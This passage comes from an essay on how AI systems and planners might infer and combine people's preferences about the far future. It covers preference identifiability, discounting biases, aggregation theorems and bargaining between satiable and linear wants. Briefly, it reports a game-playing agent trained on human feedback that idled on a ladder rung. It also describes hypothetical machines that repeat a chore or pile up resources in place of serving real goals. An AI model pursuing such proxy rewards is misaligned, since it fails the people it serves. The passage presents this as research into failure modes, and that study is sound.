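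Nearly everyone would reject the second and third accounts as absurd, but Mindermann and Armstrong argue that a machine wouldn't reject them as needlessly complicated. They measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

1. Any account of Marta's wants and planner allows us to compute her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of her behaviour.
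2. Each of the three accounts above needs only that description and a few extra lines.
3. So they are about as simple as any account can be.
4. An account that we would find reasonable also has to record how strong each of her biases is and when it operates, which makes it longer.

A machine that prefers simpler accounts therefore tends to choose bad ones. Even if it found the reasonable account, there would be another of about the same length in which she wants the exact opposite and her planner acts against her wants.

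The first three steps hold for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. The fourth is a conjecture, which Mindermann and Armstrong support with examples. For instance, irrelevant numbers seem to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full account of a person's biases would have to include such details. Many people have looked for a simple theory of human error without success, though someone may still find one.

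People constantly infer each other's wants, and they often agree. If Marta slips on a riverbank and falls in, her neighbour assumes she didn't want to get wet. Mindermann and Armstrong infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as rational, and that nobody could derive these assumptions from observation alone. They call them "normative assumptions" and think a machine needs some too. With a few, it may be able to infer the rest from data.

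A designer has few shared assumptions to rely on for the far future. Hardly anyone doubts that Marta fell in by accident, but economists and philosophers still disagree about whether it is a mistake to give later people less weight. A designer who builds in an answer takes a side in that dispute, and it will then look as if the machine learned that answer from Marta's behaviour.

### When a short reach counts as a bias

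One way to supply an assumption is to write a particular weakness into the model. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for people who give in to temptation. In their model, a benefit that comes after a delay d has the weight

1/(1 + kd)

where a larger k means more impatience. This is hyperbolic discounting, and unlike a constant rate, it leads people to change their minds as time passes. With k = 1 per day, a person prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. When the 30th day arrives, she takes the $100.

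Evans and colleagues distinguish people who foresee this from people who don't. Alice, who doesn't, takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. Beth has similar tastes but knows herself better, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop. In one test, the researchers gave their program three trips by the same person, who ate doughnuts twice and went to the café once. Under a standard model, these trips imply that she prefers doughnuts. The program gave a 59 percent probability that she prefers the café, because someone who prefers it but is easily tempted would be expected to behave this way. The researchers also showed single trips like Alice's and Beth's to 120 people who already had evidence that the walker liked the café. These participants also found temptation the most plausible explanation.

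A designer could explain Marta's neglect of the far future in the same way. Suppose she behaves as if k were 0.05 per year, which gives a clean river in 500 years 1/26 of the weight of a clean river today. If this discounting is part of what she values, keeping the river clean for the next 10,000 years is worth about as much to her as 124 clean years would be if she had them all now. If it is a bias, and she really values every year equally, it is worth the full 10,000. Both readings predict the same behaviour, but if the discounting is a bias, a machine acting for her should sacrifice up to 80 times as much to keep the river clean.

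Most of the evidence of bias in Alice's case is missing in Marta's. Alice set off for the café, so we can see two of her wants conflict. Marta won't live to the year 2500, so she can't find then that she has changed her mind about it. People can also tell us that they disown a habit, as smokers do when they say they wish they could quit. If Marta says she is ashamed of how little she thinks about later generations, we have some reason to treat her neglect as a failing. If she calmly says that the year 2500 isn't her concern, a designer who calls this a bias is disagreeing with her about ethics. The designer may be right, but the disagreement isn't evidence about what she wants.

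Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* that even if Marta's impatience is certainly a bias, a machine can't always remove it and keep the rest of her preferences. A simpler example than theirs explains why. Suppose Marta gives half weight to anything an hour away. She can stay at home, which is worth 0 to her, or walk an hour to the river and then either swim or sit on the bank.

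In one account of her wants, the walk is worth −8, the swim 20 and sitting 10. She halves the value of the second hour, so going for a swim is worth −8 + 20/2 = 2. She goes, and she swims rather than sits. In another account, she loves the walk and dislikes what follows. The walk is worth 12, the swim −20 and sitting −30. Going for a swim is worth 12 − 20/2 = 2, so she makes the same choices. No observation of her choices can separate the two accounts. But if a machine corrects her impatience by giving the second hour full weight, it will send her to the river on the first account, where the trip is worth 12, and keep her at home on the second, where it is worth −8.

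Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is very general. When a machine must plan with a different pattern of discounting from the person it observes, there are some environments, and usually nearly all, in which even unlimited observation leaves her wants too ambiguous for the machine to plan by. The result covers people who ignore everything beyond a fixed number of steps, the closest match in the paper to wants that extend only to the near future. The proof assumes that every sequence of choices ends after a limited number of steps, but it would be surprising if longer horizons made the task easier.

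### Mistaking means for ends

Learning from choices can also go wrong even when a person makes no mistakes. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables more, in which case a helpful machine should cook more of them, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health, in which case it should look for a healthier ice cream.

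The researchers separate the reward r of a situation, which is how much a person wants it for its own sake, from its value V, which reflects the rewards she can expect from there on. A dentist's waiting room has a low reward and a fairly high value. A machine confuses the two if it learns a mixture,

(1 − β) × r + β × V

where β is the degree of confusion, from just above 0 to 1. One might expect a small β to be harmless, or even helpful, since it encourages the machine to do things that lead somewhere good. Marklund and colleagues show that it can be disastrous, using an example with a long wait, a chore and a prize.

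Suppose that the wait lasts 98 days on average, and that the chore and the prize then take a day each before the next wait begins. The wait is worth nothing, the chore −1 and the prize 1,000. A machine with the correct values repeats the whole cycle and earns 999 points every 100 days, or about 10 a day. If it mistakenly values the chore at 50, a twentieth as much as the prize, it calculates that the cycle earns 1,050 points every 100 days, or 10.5 a day, while repeating the chore for ever earns 50 a day. So it repeats the chore, and the person it serves gets −1 a day, the worst result possible in the example. The researchers prove that, however small the confusion, this happens once the prize is large enough and the wait long enough.

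They identify two conditions that make such failures likely. Opportunities to get the things people most want for their own sake must be rare, and some way of working towards those things must be unpleasant or dull in itself but easy to repeat. Everyday life often meets both conditions. For example, Marta may work overtime to pay for a week at the sea with her grandchildren. A machine that managed her diary and counted overtime as even slightly good in itself might fill every week with it, because overtime is always available and her grandchildren are free only in August.

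The standard way of learning from comparisons tends to produce this confusion. It assumes that people judge only what they see, but according to *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), they judge an unfinished course of events partly by imagining how it will continue. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose between single steps this way, the standard method learns V instead of r. For example, in the computer game *Montezuma's Revenge*, a player has to use a ladder to reach a key. A program that had learned its goals from human feedback climbed to the top rung and stayed there, apparently because people had liked seeing it on the way to the key.

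The theorem about small confusions covers only the three-part example. The paper that proves it predicts that the problem arises much more widely, but acknowledges that its definition of confusion is probably too strict for real cases. Nobody has shown how often the problem causes serious harm outside games.

If it does arise widely, the everyday wants in the surveys are a poor basis for a model of the far future, because so many of them are for means to something else. People hope for money, steady work and honest government at least partly because of what these lead to, such as time with their families. Marta may support the water treatment plant only because it keeps the river clean enough to swim in. A machine that treated the plant as an end in itself could still be rebuilding it in 2500, even if nobody swims there anymore or the river stays clean without it.

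This is also a difficulty for Christiano's defence of narrow value learning. Acquiring resources is a means that a machine can repeat for ever, and it might accumulate them on Marta's behalf without ever spending them on anything she cares about. Christiano could answer that Marta also wants to stay in control, so she would notice and tell it to stop. This answer works well for a machine that reports to her every week, but less well for plans that will run long after her death.

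### Filling in the far-future part of the model

Designers who can't infer Marta's far-future preferences from her behaviour still have several options. One is to extrapolate from her nearer wants, either by extending a curve fitted to them or by working out what she would want after ideal reflection. The discussion of *What is ambitious value learning?* includes a modest version of the second approach, in which the machine first learns only how Marta would like to live while she works out her values, for example in a safe place with time to think and people to talk to. It then computes how such lives would go and learns her full preferences from where they lead. The post's author replies that this still assumes people may be wrong about everything except how they want their lives to go. People say they don't want to be manipulated, for instance, but they might be better off if they let a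 machine argue with them about their values.

Marta's record fits several patterns, so in any extrapolation something other than Marta determines which one continues. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested which pattern language models extend. The researchers showed each model up to 40 choices by an imaginary user in which a moral value always came with a superficial feature. For example, the user might always prefer an assistant that avoided harm and used formal language to one that was fair and used informal language. The researchers then swapped the features, so the model had to predict whether the user would stay with the value or with the style.

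Across nine models, the prediction followed the value only 30 percent of the time, when guessing would have given 50 percent. When the researchers told the models to look for the deeper value, the rate rose but stayed below 50 percent. Newer models may do better, but even a perfect model couldn't have determined the answer, because a user who simply liked formal language would have made the same choices. Marta's concern for a clean river over the next 50 years is consistent with an even wider range of preferences about the years after that.

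Instead of guessing, designers could give the far future a weight of zero, but this is a bad way to represent a preference gap. Zero attributes no want to Marta that she hasn't shown, and it is accurate if her wants really do stop within her grandchildren's lifetimes. However, it also treats her as indifferent to anything later, and a machine will act on that. If a way of disposing of waste saves her one cent and kills the river in 2200, the machine will choose it, though Marta would reject it at once. The problem is worse with more capable machines, because a better planner will find more ways to gain a cent by harming something that has no weight in the model.

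Designers might prefer to keep several possibilities open. The obvious method is to give each one a probability and take the average, but this can settle the matter almost as firmly as a guess. Suppose that a machine is 90 percent sure that Marta's want is satiable, as in U2, and gives U1 the other 10 percent. In the choice between a million lives for certain and a 1 percent chance of a billion, the gamble is better by 9,000,000 if U1 is right and worse by about 622,000 if U2 is right. The average difference is

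0.1 × 9,000,000 − 0.9 × 622,000 = 340,200

so the machine takes the gamble, against what it thinks she most probably wants. It would do so with any probability of U1 above about 6.5 percent, and with larger numbers of lives an even smaller probability would be enough.

A more cautious machine would act only on rankings that all plausible models share, such as a clean river over a poisoned one. Otherwise it would leave options open and defer to people. This fits the evidence that people have a few broad rankings of far-future outcomes and many gaps. It also suits Christiano's narrow approach, in which the machine keeps asking its users what they want as circumstances change.

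But deferring to people relies on their having a preference to report when the machine asks. Ghafouri and colleagues warn that people often answer without having a view, or make one up from cues in the question. A machine that defers to such answers will be acting on its own wording. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, go further and argue that asking about a preference helps to form it. A machine that consulted Marta every week about the year 2500 would probably soon give her preferences about it, and its choice of questions would influence what they were. Kanwal and Tran think designers should therefore aim to govern how AI systems change people's preferences, so that the changes are ones people would endorse on reflection and don't result from manipulation. Deferring also takes time. If the mine will open next month unless someone objects, a machine that waits for Marta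 to make up her mind is in effect letting it open.

The remaining option is to stop relying on preferences for this part of the model. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, criticise treating human values as preferences that a machine should satisfy. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, and that these may be impossible to put on a single scale. Using a score such as r assumes a single scale, because the score ranks every pair of outcomes. In their view, it is suitable only for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade their values off against one another. They mention ways to leave some pairs unranked, such as giving each outcome a range of scores, but their main proposal is that AI systems should follow norms that suit their roles and that everyone concerned has negotiated and agreed on.

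A machine that plans waterworks could then follow a rule against leaving poison for later generations, as the Swedish repository's planners do, without a theory of what Marta wants for the year 2500. People accept many such rules without being able to say how they rank the outcomes. A doctor can know that she mustn't operate without a patient's consent even if she doesn't know the patient's preferences over all possible lives.

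But we have few norms for the far future, and most of them only forbid particular harms. They give a planner little help in deciding whether to spend a tenth of a city's budget on a small reduction in the risk of extinction, and no existing profession has an established practice for the planner to copy. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues could reply that no single machine should make decisions of that size, and that people should first agree on a norm. The people of 2500 can't take part in that negotiation, so the norm would depend on how much the participants care about them. Marta and her neighbour, whose concern ends after 80 years, would want different norms.

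## Combining people whose wants reach different distances

Suppose Marta's valley has a hundred residents, who must decide together what to leave there for the people of 2500. Five have firm views. The other 95 care about the river for as long as their grandchildren will use it, and have no ranking of what might come afterwards. Planners often combine preferences by scoring each outcome for each person and adding up the scores. This method requires a score for every outcome even when a person has no ranking, so the planner gives her the same score for all of them, which treats her as indifferent.

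The five residents with views then decide the matter for everyone. The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem in 1955 that explains why, and Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, restates it. Suppose that each person's preferences, and the group's, are complete and follow the standard rules for choosing between gambles. Suppose also that the group is indifferent between two options whenever everyone in it is. The group's score for an outcome must then be

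V = c + w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + w₁₀₀V₁₀₀

where V₁ is the first person's score, w₁ is a fixed weight and c is a constant. If 95 people have the same score for every far-future outcome, those scores cancel when we compare two outcomes.

Under a stronger condition, the group should prefer an option if at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative. If only one of 100 residents has a preference about the year 2500, that resident could then decide for everyone. Pitis leaves this condition out of his main result because the one person with a view might be a sociopath. Without it, the group may do the opposite of what that person wants, but the other 99 still have no influence on the choice.

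### When most people have no view

Scoring the 95 as indifferent is fair if they really don't mind. When friends choose a film and only two of them care which, the others lose nothing by letting those two decide. But Harsanyi's theorem assumes complete rankings, so it doesn't cover people with preference gaps. Many of the 95 probably have such gaps. They may never have thought about the year 2500, and that doesn't mean they agree to whatever the five want.

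The five can also prevail when the others have views. Suppose a dam would cost each of the 95 the equivalent of $10, and each of the five values its effect on the year 2500 at $200 more than the dam costs them. The total net benefit to the five, $1,000, then exceeds the total cost to the 95, $950.

The planner could count silence as abstention instead. In a simple sum this changes nothing, because an abstention and a zero both add nothing. It matters when the planner takes an average. Say the five would each pay $200 to keep a forest standing until 2500. If the other 95 count as zeros, the forest is worth $1,000 to the valley. If they abstain, and the planner applies the five's average to all 100 people, it is worth $20,000.

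Abstention does avoid attributing views to people who haven't expressed any. It also allows the residents to set a quorum, so that no decision about the far future is valid unless half of them have a view on it. This would protect the 95 from the five, but if too few people have views, things stay as they are, which may mean a mine opens next month. A quorum also penalises the five for thinking about a question their neighbours ignored.

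Alternatively, the planner could assume that people without a view would like the chance to form one later, and keep their options open. Suppose that felling an old forest would earn the valley $1,000, and that the forest would never grow back. If there is a probability p that the residents will come to value it at $10,000, they should keep it when

p × 10,000 > 1,000

so when p is above 10 percent. This asks much less of the 95 than a ranking would. But somebody has to guess p, and some decisions close off an option whichever way they go. If the valley stays wild until 2500, it can't have a town with five centuries of history.

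Keeping options open also favors humanity's survival. Extinction ends every other option, so a planner who follows this rule will give up a good deal to prevent it. The few people who told Coleman and colleagues that extinction would be good could reasonably complain that the planner has taken sides against them.

The residents could also treat their silence as a reason to deliberate. In *The Choice of the Social Discount Rate*, Ogami discusses whether a group of randomly selected citizens could help choose the discount rate for public projects. If the valley picked 20 residents at random, the panel would on average include one of the five, and would have a 32 percent chance of including none. Most members would therefore start without a view, hear the evidence and have time to think.

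The drawback is that panel members may adopt the views of whoever speaks best. The other 80 residents also won't have heard the evidence, so they may not recognise the verdict as theirs. The residents could check the verdict by running several panels separately. If the panels agree, the residents probably already had a partly formed preference. If the panels disagree, it would be a mistake to treat any one panel's verdict as what the residents want.

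The best approach depends on the question. We don't need a panel to know that the 95 would reject a poisoned river. If the choice is between a town and a forest, it makes sense to keep both possible while that takes little sacrifice, and to convene panels when the choice can't be put off any longer. Scoring people as indifferent is hard to defend unless they have heard the question and said that they don't mind.

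### Averaging two discount rates

Even people who all have views about the far future may give it very different weights. Suppose that Marta discounts at 0.5 percent a year and her neighbour at 5 percent, and that a village trust acts for both. If it averages their weights, a benefit in t years counts for

W(t) = (exp(−0.05t) + exp(−0.005t))/2

and the constant rate that would give the same weight is −ln(W)/t.

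| Delay | Neighbour's weight | Marta's weight | Average | Implied yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.607 | 0.951 | 0.779 | 2.5% |
| 100 years | 0.007 | 0.607 | 0.307 | 1.2% |
| 500 years | almost 0 | 0.082 | 0.041 | 0.6% |

The implied rate starts near 2.75 percent, the average of the two rates, and falls towards Marta's. Her neighbour gives so little weight to events a century away that Marta's weight makes up nearly all of the average. For the distant future, a high discount rate therefore has much the same effect as expressing no preference. If 95 residents discounted at 5 percent and five at 0.5 percent, the five would supply 99.8 percent of the group's weight on the 200th year.

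The economist Martin Weitzman made falling rates of this kind well known. For *Gamma Discounting* (2001), he asked 2,160 economists which rate they would use for projects to limit climate change, and their answers averaged about 4 percent. He then averaged the weights instead of the rates, and recommended a rate of about 4 percent for the first five years, falling in steps to about 1 percent between 76 and 300 years and to zero after that. He assumed that each economist's rate stays constant forever, that all the economists count equally, and that their answers follow a gamma distribution. These rates discount goods, so they also reflect expected economic growth.

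Weitzman's method is better suited to uncertainty about a single true rate than to disagreement between people who have different rates. If the economists were all estimating one true rate, such as the future return on investment, we might learn in time who was right, so we could make a plan today for each possible answer and later follow the one that fits. But Marta and her neighbour aren't estimating anything. If the trustees who succeed them have the same two rates, they will still disagree in 50 years and will then average their weights afresh.

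Suppose the trust owns some oaks. Felling them in 50 years would bring 100 units of benefit, and felling them in 70 years would bring 130. At today's average weights of 0.430 and 0.367, the earlier felling is worth 43 and the later one 48, so the trust plans to wait. When the 50th year arrives, felling immediately is worth 100 and waiting 20 more years is worth only 83, so the trust fells the oaks. Neither side has changed its mind, since Marta's side always wanted to wait and her neighbour's always wanted to fell. But the neighbour hardly cared 50 years in advance, whereas his successors care a lot in the 50th year.

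The economists Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved in *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015) that this happens with methods other than averaging. They assume that everyone shares the same stream of benefits, as the valley shares its river, and that each person discounts at a constant rate. They also assume that the group applies the same method at every date, follows any unanimous preference and gives no single person all the power. Under these assumptions, if people's rates differ at all, the group will make plans that it later wants to change. In an earlier experiment by the pair, people chose on behalf of others with different discount rates. About three quarters of the choosers favoured the present in a way that leads to such reversals, and fewer than 2 percent were consistent over time.

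The valley's residents could avoid reversals by voting on one constant rate. If a third resident discounts at 2 percent, a majority would prefer 2 percent to either extreme. The plan would then hold, but the group would always discount at the middle resident's rate. *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Pakhnin, 2023) surveys the difficulties with repeated votes and some ways around them.

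A common discount rate may be unnecessary when people consume their benefits separately, a case Pakhnin distinguishes from shared consumption. Long, Zerbe and Davis, in *The Social Discount Rate as a Function of Individuals’ Time Preferences*, argue that analysts who want to know whether a project increases total wealth should discount each citizen's benefits at that citizen's own rate. If a project will pay Marta and her neighbour $100 each in 50 years, its present value is $86 by this method and $51 at a common rate of 2.75 percent. This method doesn't help with the far future, because nobody alive can own a private share of a clean river in 2500.

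### Counting later generations too

The economists Tangren Feng and Shaowei Ke reached a more hopeful result by counting people in every generation. In *Social Discounting and Intergenerational Pareto* (2018), the planner has to follow a preference only when everyone in every generation shares it, and has to give each of them some weight. They show that the planner can then discount at one constant rate. If the planner looks far enough ahead, and barring special cases, this rate has to be lower than the most patient person's long-run rate. In the valley, it would have to be below 0.5 percent.

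A simplified version with one kind of person shows why. Suppose that each generation gives the next one a fraction d of the weight it gives itself, and that the planner uses a fraction D. A benefit to our children's generation then has a total weight of D. Our own concern for them contributes d of this, so the weight left for their own preferences is

D − d

For their preferences to count at all, this must be above zero, so D must be larger than d. The planner has to be more patient than we are because our children also care about what happens to them.

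Feng and Ke assume that the later generations will exist and that we can describe their preferences, so we can't use their result to decide how much the valley should pay to make sure there are later generations. People who think only the living should have a say can also reject their starting point.

### Why a machine that serves several people needs a memory

Engineers often train a machine by rewarding each action according to the situation, regardless of what happened before. Pitis proves that such a reward can't consistently serve people with different time preferences. His main example is one person with two aims, but he applies the same mathematics to a household robot that serves a couple, Alice and Bob.

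Each day, the person can work or play. A day of play is worth 0.5, and its value halves with each day of delay. A day of work is worth 0.3, and its value falls by 10 percent with each day of delay.

| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work every day | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. But the same table applies every day, so she plays every day, which is the worst of the four plans.

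The theorem keeps Harsanyi's assumptions and adds that today's ranking of tomorrow's plans must match the ranking people will have tomorrow. The method must also work for any combination of preferences and take everyone's into account, and there must be at least three courses of action, none of which is a mixture of the other two. Pitis shows that no reward that ignores history can meet all these conditions. To see why, suppose Marta is indifferent between two plans and her neighbour isn't. The group's preference between them then depends on him alone, so it must fade with delay at his rate, 5 percent. If he is indifferent and she isn't, the same reasoning gives her rate, 0.5 percent, but the group can't discount at both rates.

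A machine can solve the problem by storing a weight for each aim and multiplying it after each day by that aim's discount factor. After a day of play, play has a weight of 0.5 and work 0.9. Working from then on is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70. Playing for one more day first is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 3 = 2.68, so the machine starts work as planned. It has to store only one extra number for each aim or person.

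If the trust kept such a record, Marta's side would have a weight of 0.78 in the 50th year and her neighbour's 0.08, and the oaks would be left standing. The neighbour's successors might well ask why Marta's side now has nearly ten times as much say. Pitis thinks this would be a fair objection, because under a perfectly consistent plan the first generation decides for all the others. He suggests letting the old weights fade gradually as people's current preferences replace them. In one version of his example, the person comes to value an occasional day of play. If she keeps 98 percent of the old weights at each step, she plays once, works for 50 days and then plays every tenth day. By the standards she had on the first day, this is worth 3.198, compared with 3.200 if she had to follow her first plan for ever.

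She loses so little because she discounts the future and hardly cares about the days she gives up control over. Someone who gave every century equal weight would lose much more by letting their successors change the plan.

People could also take turns. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024), in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*, propose that an AI system could reflect different people's values at different times. For example, an assistant that books restaurants for five friends could keep track of whose favourite they have visited. In the valley, Marta's neighbour would happily take the early turns and leave her the late ones. Suppose each is entitled to half of the river's benefits every year. If he gives her two units in the 100th year in exchange for one this year, he gains 1 and loses about 0.01, while she loses 1 and gains 1.21. Both do better than they would by averaging their rates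 and sharing each year equally.

### Trade between satiable and linear wants

People can also gain from trade if they want different amounts. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse explore this in two essays for Forethought, a research organisation. They write about moral views of how good the future would be, rather than ordinary people's wants, but the arithmetic is the same. In *No Easy Eutopia*, they measure a future's value by comparing it with a gamble. A future is half as good as the best we could achieve if it is exactly as good as a gamble with equal chances of that best future and extinction. They consider only views that rank every pair of outcomes, so their analysis doesn't cover preference gaps.

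They imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people live happily and freely, at peace and without damaging nature. For someone whose wants are fully met at about this level, the future can hardly get better. For someone with linear wants, even an ideal society filling the whole Milky Way would achieve only a 20-billionth of what is possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. That person would give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.001 percent chance of the best future, even if the alternative were extinction.

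Suppose Marta and her cousin have to divide 100 units of resources. Marta's satisfaction with x units is 1 − exp(−3x), so one unit gives her about 95 percent of the satisfaction she could ever get. Her cousin's satisfaction increases linearly with the number of units.

| Arrangement | Marta's satisfaction | Cousin's satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| They toss a coin for everything | 50% | 50% |
| 50 units each | 100% | 50% |
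| 1 for Marta, 99 for her cousin | 95% | 99% |
| 3 for Marta, 97 for her cousin | 99.99% | 97% |

Marta and her cousin both do much better if she takes one unit and her cousin takes 99 than they would with a coin toss or a fight that either could win. If they already own 50 each, Marta has no reason to give up 49 for nothing, because her satisfaction would fall from 100 to 95 percent. Her cousin would have to offer something she can't get from more resources, such as a promise never to build in her valley. The offer could be small, because she hardly values the units she would give up.

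Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) compares this to a collector who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He can acquire most of them with a small fraction of the world's wealth, because most owners would rather have his money. Similarly, people who want a common-sense utopia could have the Milky Way, while those with linear wants take all the other galaxies. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill gives the example of environmentalists who keep the Earth while utilitarians spread joy to distant galaxies.

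If most people's far-future wants are satiable, satisfying them in this way should take few resources. But someone has to bargain on their behalf, because the 95 residents with no view of the year 2500 wouldn't know what to ask for and might trade away their share of it for very little.

### Why the trade may fail

MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that wants will stay satiable once people are very rich. Suppose Marta's first unit is worth 95 points to her because it covers everything she needs, and each further unit is worth one point because she can spend it on art the size of a planet. While resources are scarce, she looks satiable. But with 100 units to divide, one unit gives her only 49 percent of the 194 points she could get from all of them. She and her cousin would then compete for the other 99 units because, for each of them, every extra unit is worth as much as the last. The two could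 therefore reach very different agreements depending on whether they bargain before or after they become rich.

Two people with linear wants usually have little to gain from trade. If both want all 100 units for different purposes, whatever one gains the other loses. They can both gain if some use of the resources serves both purposes. For example, someone who cares only about bliss and someone who cares mainly about wisdom might agree to create people who have both. This is harder when each wants something very specific. Forethought's example is two people who both value worship but disagree about which god deserves it. Either of them could more easily bargain with an environmentalist.

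A more serious danger is that people will make threats. Suppose Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice doesn't. She can threaten to mistreat animals unless he hands over some of his resources. If he agrees, he has fewer left for what he values. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, the animals suffer. In both cases, he would probably have preferred a world without Alice.

Satiable wants offer little protection here, because a person satisfied by a small amount of good may also mind a small amount of bad. Suppose Marta counts good and bad things separately, with the same upper limit on how much each can matter. If one star system full of good things takes her more than halfway to the limit for good, one full of bad things takes her more than halfway to the limit for bad. Forethought calculates that a civilisation spread across 10^22 stars would then lose over half of its possible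 value if one part in 10^22 of it were bad. Marta's cousin could therefore ruin the future for her by using a tiny fraction of his 99 units for things she considers bad.

MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that they haven't studied threats closely, and they aren't sure that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them. They also warn that a majority may ban what a minority values most, or that a few people may hold all the power and have no need to bargain with the rest. Even so, they think compromise is the most likely way to reach a future close to the best one. MacAskill's best guess is that, if humanity survives, the future's expected value is 5 to 10 percent of what it could be.

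### Which wants should count

So far we have counted every want, whatever it is about. Bostrom's calculation leaves out people who don't exist yet, and some philosophers would also leave out many of existing people's wants.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who describes her ambitions. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, though they will never meet again. If she succeeds and he never hears of it, it seems odd to say that his life has gone better. It seems just as odd to say that a clean river in 2500 would make Marta's life go better, since she will be long dead. A planner who wants to make Marta's life go well therefore has little reason to act on her want for a clean river then.

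The case is less clear if Marta has spent 30 years restoring the river. If a mine kills the river in 2151, many people would say that her life's work has failed, even though she never finds out. Parfit took seriously the idea that how well someone's life went can depend on whether a want about that life comes true after their death.

A planner may also be trying to find out what people think should happen, rather than how to benefit them. In that case, Marta's want counts even if fulfilling it does nothing for her. Swiss voters who supported a climate law may have expected no personal benefit from it, but their votes still counted.

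The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected to counting preferences about what other people get, which he called external preferences. Suppose a town must choose between a swimming pool and a theatre, and many people who never swim want the pool because they admire swimmers. If we count their preferences, each swimmer counts once for wanting to swim and again because someone else wants him to. Dworkin thought this denied people equal treatment, because what a person gets would depend partly on how much others like or approve of him. Harsanyi excluded preferences based on malice, envy or sadism, and later argued for excluding all external preferences.

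People alive today won't be there in the far future, so all their wants about how people live then are external in this sense. A planner who ignores all external preferences gives weight to the interests of people in 2500 only if the planner counts those people directly. A planner who also counts only people alive today gives the far future no weight.

Feng and Ke's result depends on the kind of double counting that Dworkin criticised, because a benefit to our children counts once through their own wants and again through our concern for them. If we excluded our concern, d would be zero. Any D above zero would then pass the test, and the planner would no longer have to be especially patient.

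Dworkin's objection is weaker for the far future than for the pool, because the swimmers in his example already have a vote and the people of 2500 don't. Most public decisions ignore those future people unless someone alive speaks for them. If Marta wants them to have a clean river, counting her preference gives them some representation. A resident who wants them all to follow his religion would represent them less well. The planner could accept preferences that later people should have what they need and reject those about how they should live, though the two aren't always easy to separate.

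This solution doesn't work when the question is whether there will be any later people, because if humanity dies out, there will be no later wishes that somebody could represent or count twice. A planner who excludes Marta's want for humanity to continue may have only the interests of people now alive to consider, unless the planner thinks it good in itself that there are more happy people.

### Whether policy should follow people's time preference

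A related dispute is whether governments should discount the future just because their citizens do. Kelleher and Wagner (2018) trace its current framing to a chapter by Kenneth Arrow and others in a 1996 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. "Descriptivists" want to base the discount rate on how people behave, for example on market interest rates, while "prescriptivists" want to base it on moral reasoning about how to weigh present and future benefits.

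Descriptivists appeal to democracy. In 1962 the economist Stephen Marglin described the alternative as "an authoritarian rejection of individual preferences". The political theorist Robert Goodin replied that policymakers have no more reason to copy people's impatience than to copy their trouble with large numbers. *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost Benefit Analysis* reports that philosophers concerned with later generations also see no overriding value in time preferences that are often unreflective and selfish.

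Millner points out in *Non-Paternalistic Social Discounting* that inferring society's preferences from interest rates requires a strong assumption, that the economy is already at its best possible state. Critics of this method argue that markets are incomplete and that the preferences people show in them can differ from their ethical ones. Marta may save at 5 percent for her own old age and still think the valley's council should give her great-grandchildren full weight.

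Greene (2024), in *Social bias, not time bias*, argues that both sides are discussing the wrong preference. His argument about what people prefer is roughly as follows.

1. People clearly prefer their own pleasures sooner, but this preference shrinks or disappears in experiments about other people's pleasures, and it shrinks for events that nobody experiences.
2. It seems to be a dislike of waiting. Somebody who would rather have one cookie now than two in ten hours might choose the two if she could spend those hours unconscious.
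3. Nobody waits for anything after their own death.
4. So if people care less about later generations, the best explanation is that they feel less close to them, which Greene calls social bias.

The second step rests on a thought experiment, and the people Coleman and DeSteno studied felt slightly less for a stranger in 2047 than for one in the present. Greene could answer that a stranger in 2047 also feels less close. If he is right, people's concern for others should depend on how close they feel to them rather than on when those others live, and it should stop falling once everyone is a stranger. A constant yearly discount rate would then be the wrong way to model that concern.

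Greene also thinks social bias is a better moral reason to discount than time bias, since it is less arbitrary to favour someone because she is close to us than because she lives sooner. Mogensen, in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, examines a similar justification, which he calls "discounting for kinship". He replies to Parfit's objections and identifies several apparent limitations, but finds that these limitations largely disappear for decisions that concern the whole world.

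How steep such a discount should be depends on how we measure closeness. Suppose we measured it by shared ancestry, so that each generation is half as close as the one before. With 30 years to a generation, this gives a discount rate of 2.3 percent a year for each descendant. But if every descendant has two children, the number of descendants doubles each time their closeness halves, so each generation as a whole keeps the same weight. A council that favoured the valley's descendants because they are close might therefore have no reason to discount the future benefits of a clean river, which all of them would share.

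The democratic argument also assumes that people have a discount rate for the government to follow. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue reviewed studies of how people discount the future and found estimates from minus 6 percent a year to infinity. A government that picked one of these as its citizens' rate would be making the choice itself. It would respect its citizens more by asking them about the decision at hand, such as whether to pay for a repository that will protect people for 100,000 years. It would still have to decide how far today's voters may settle the matter for people who can't vote.
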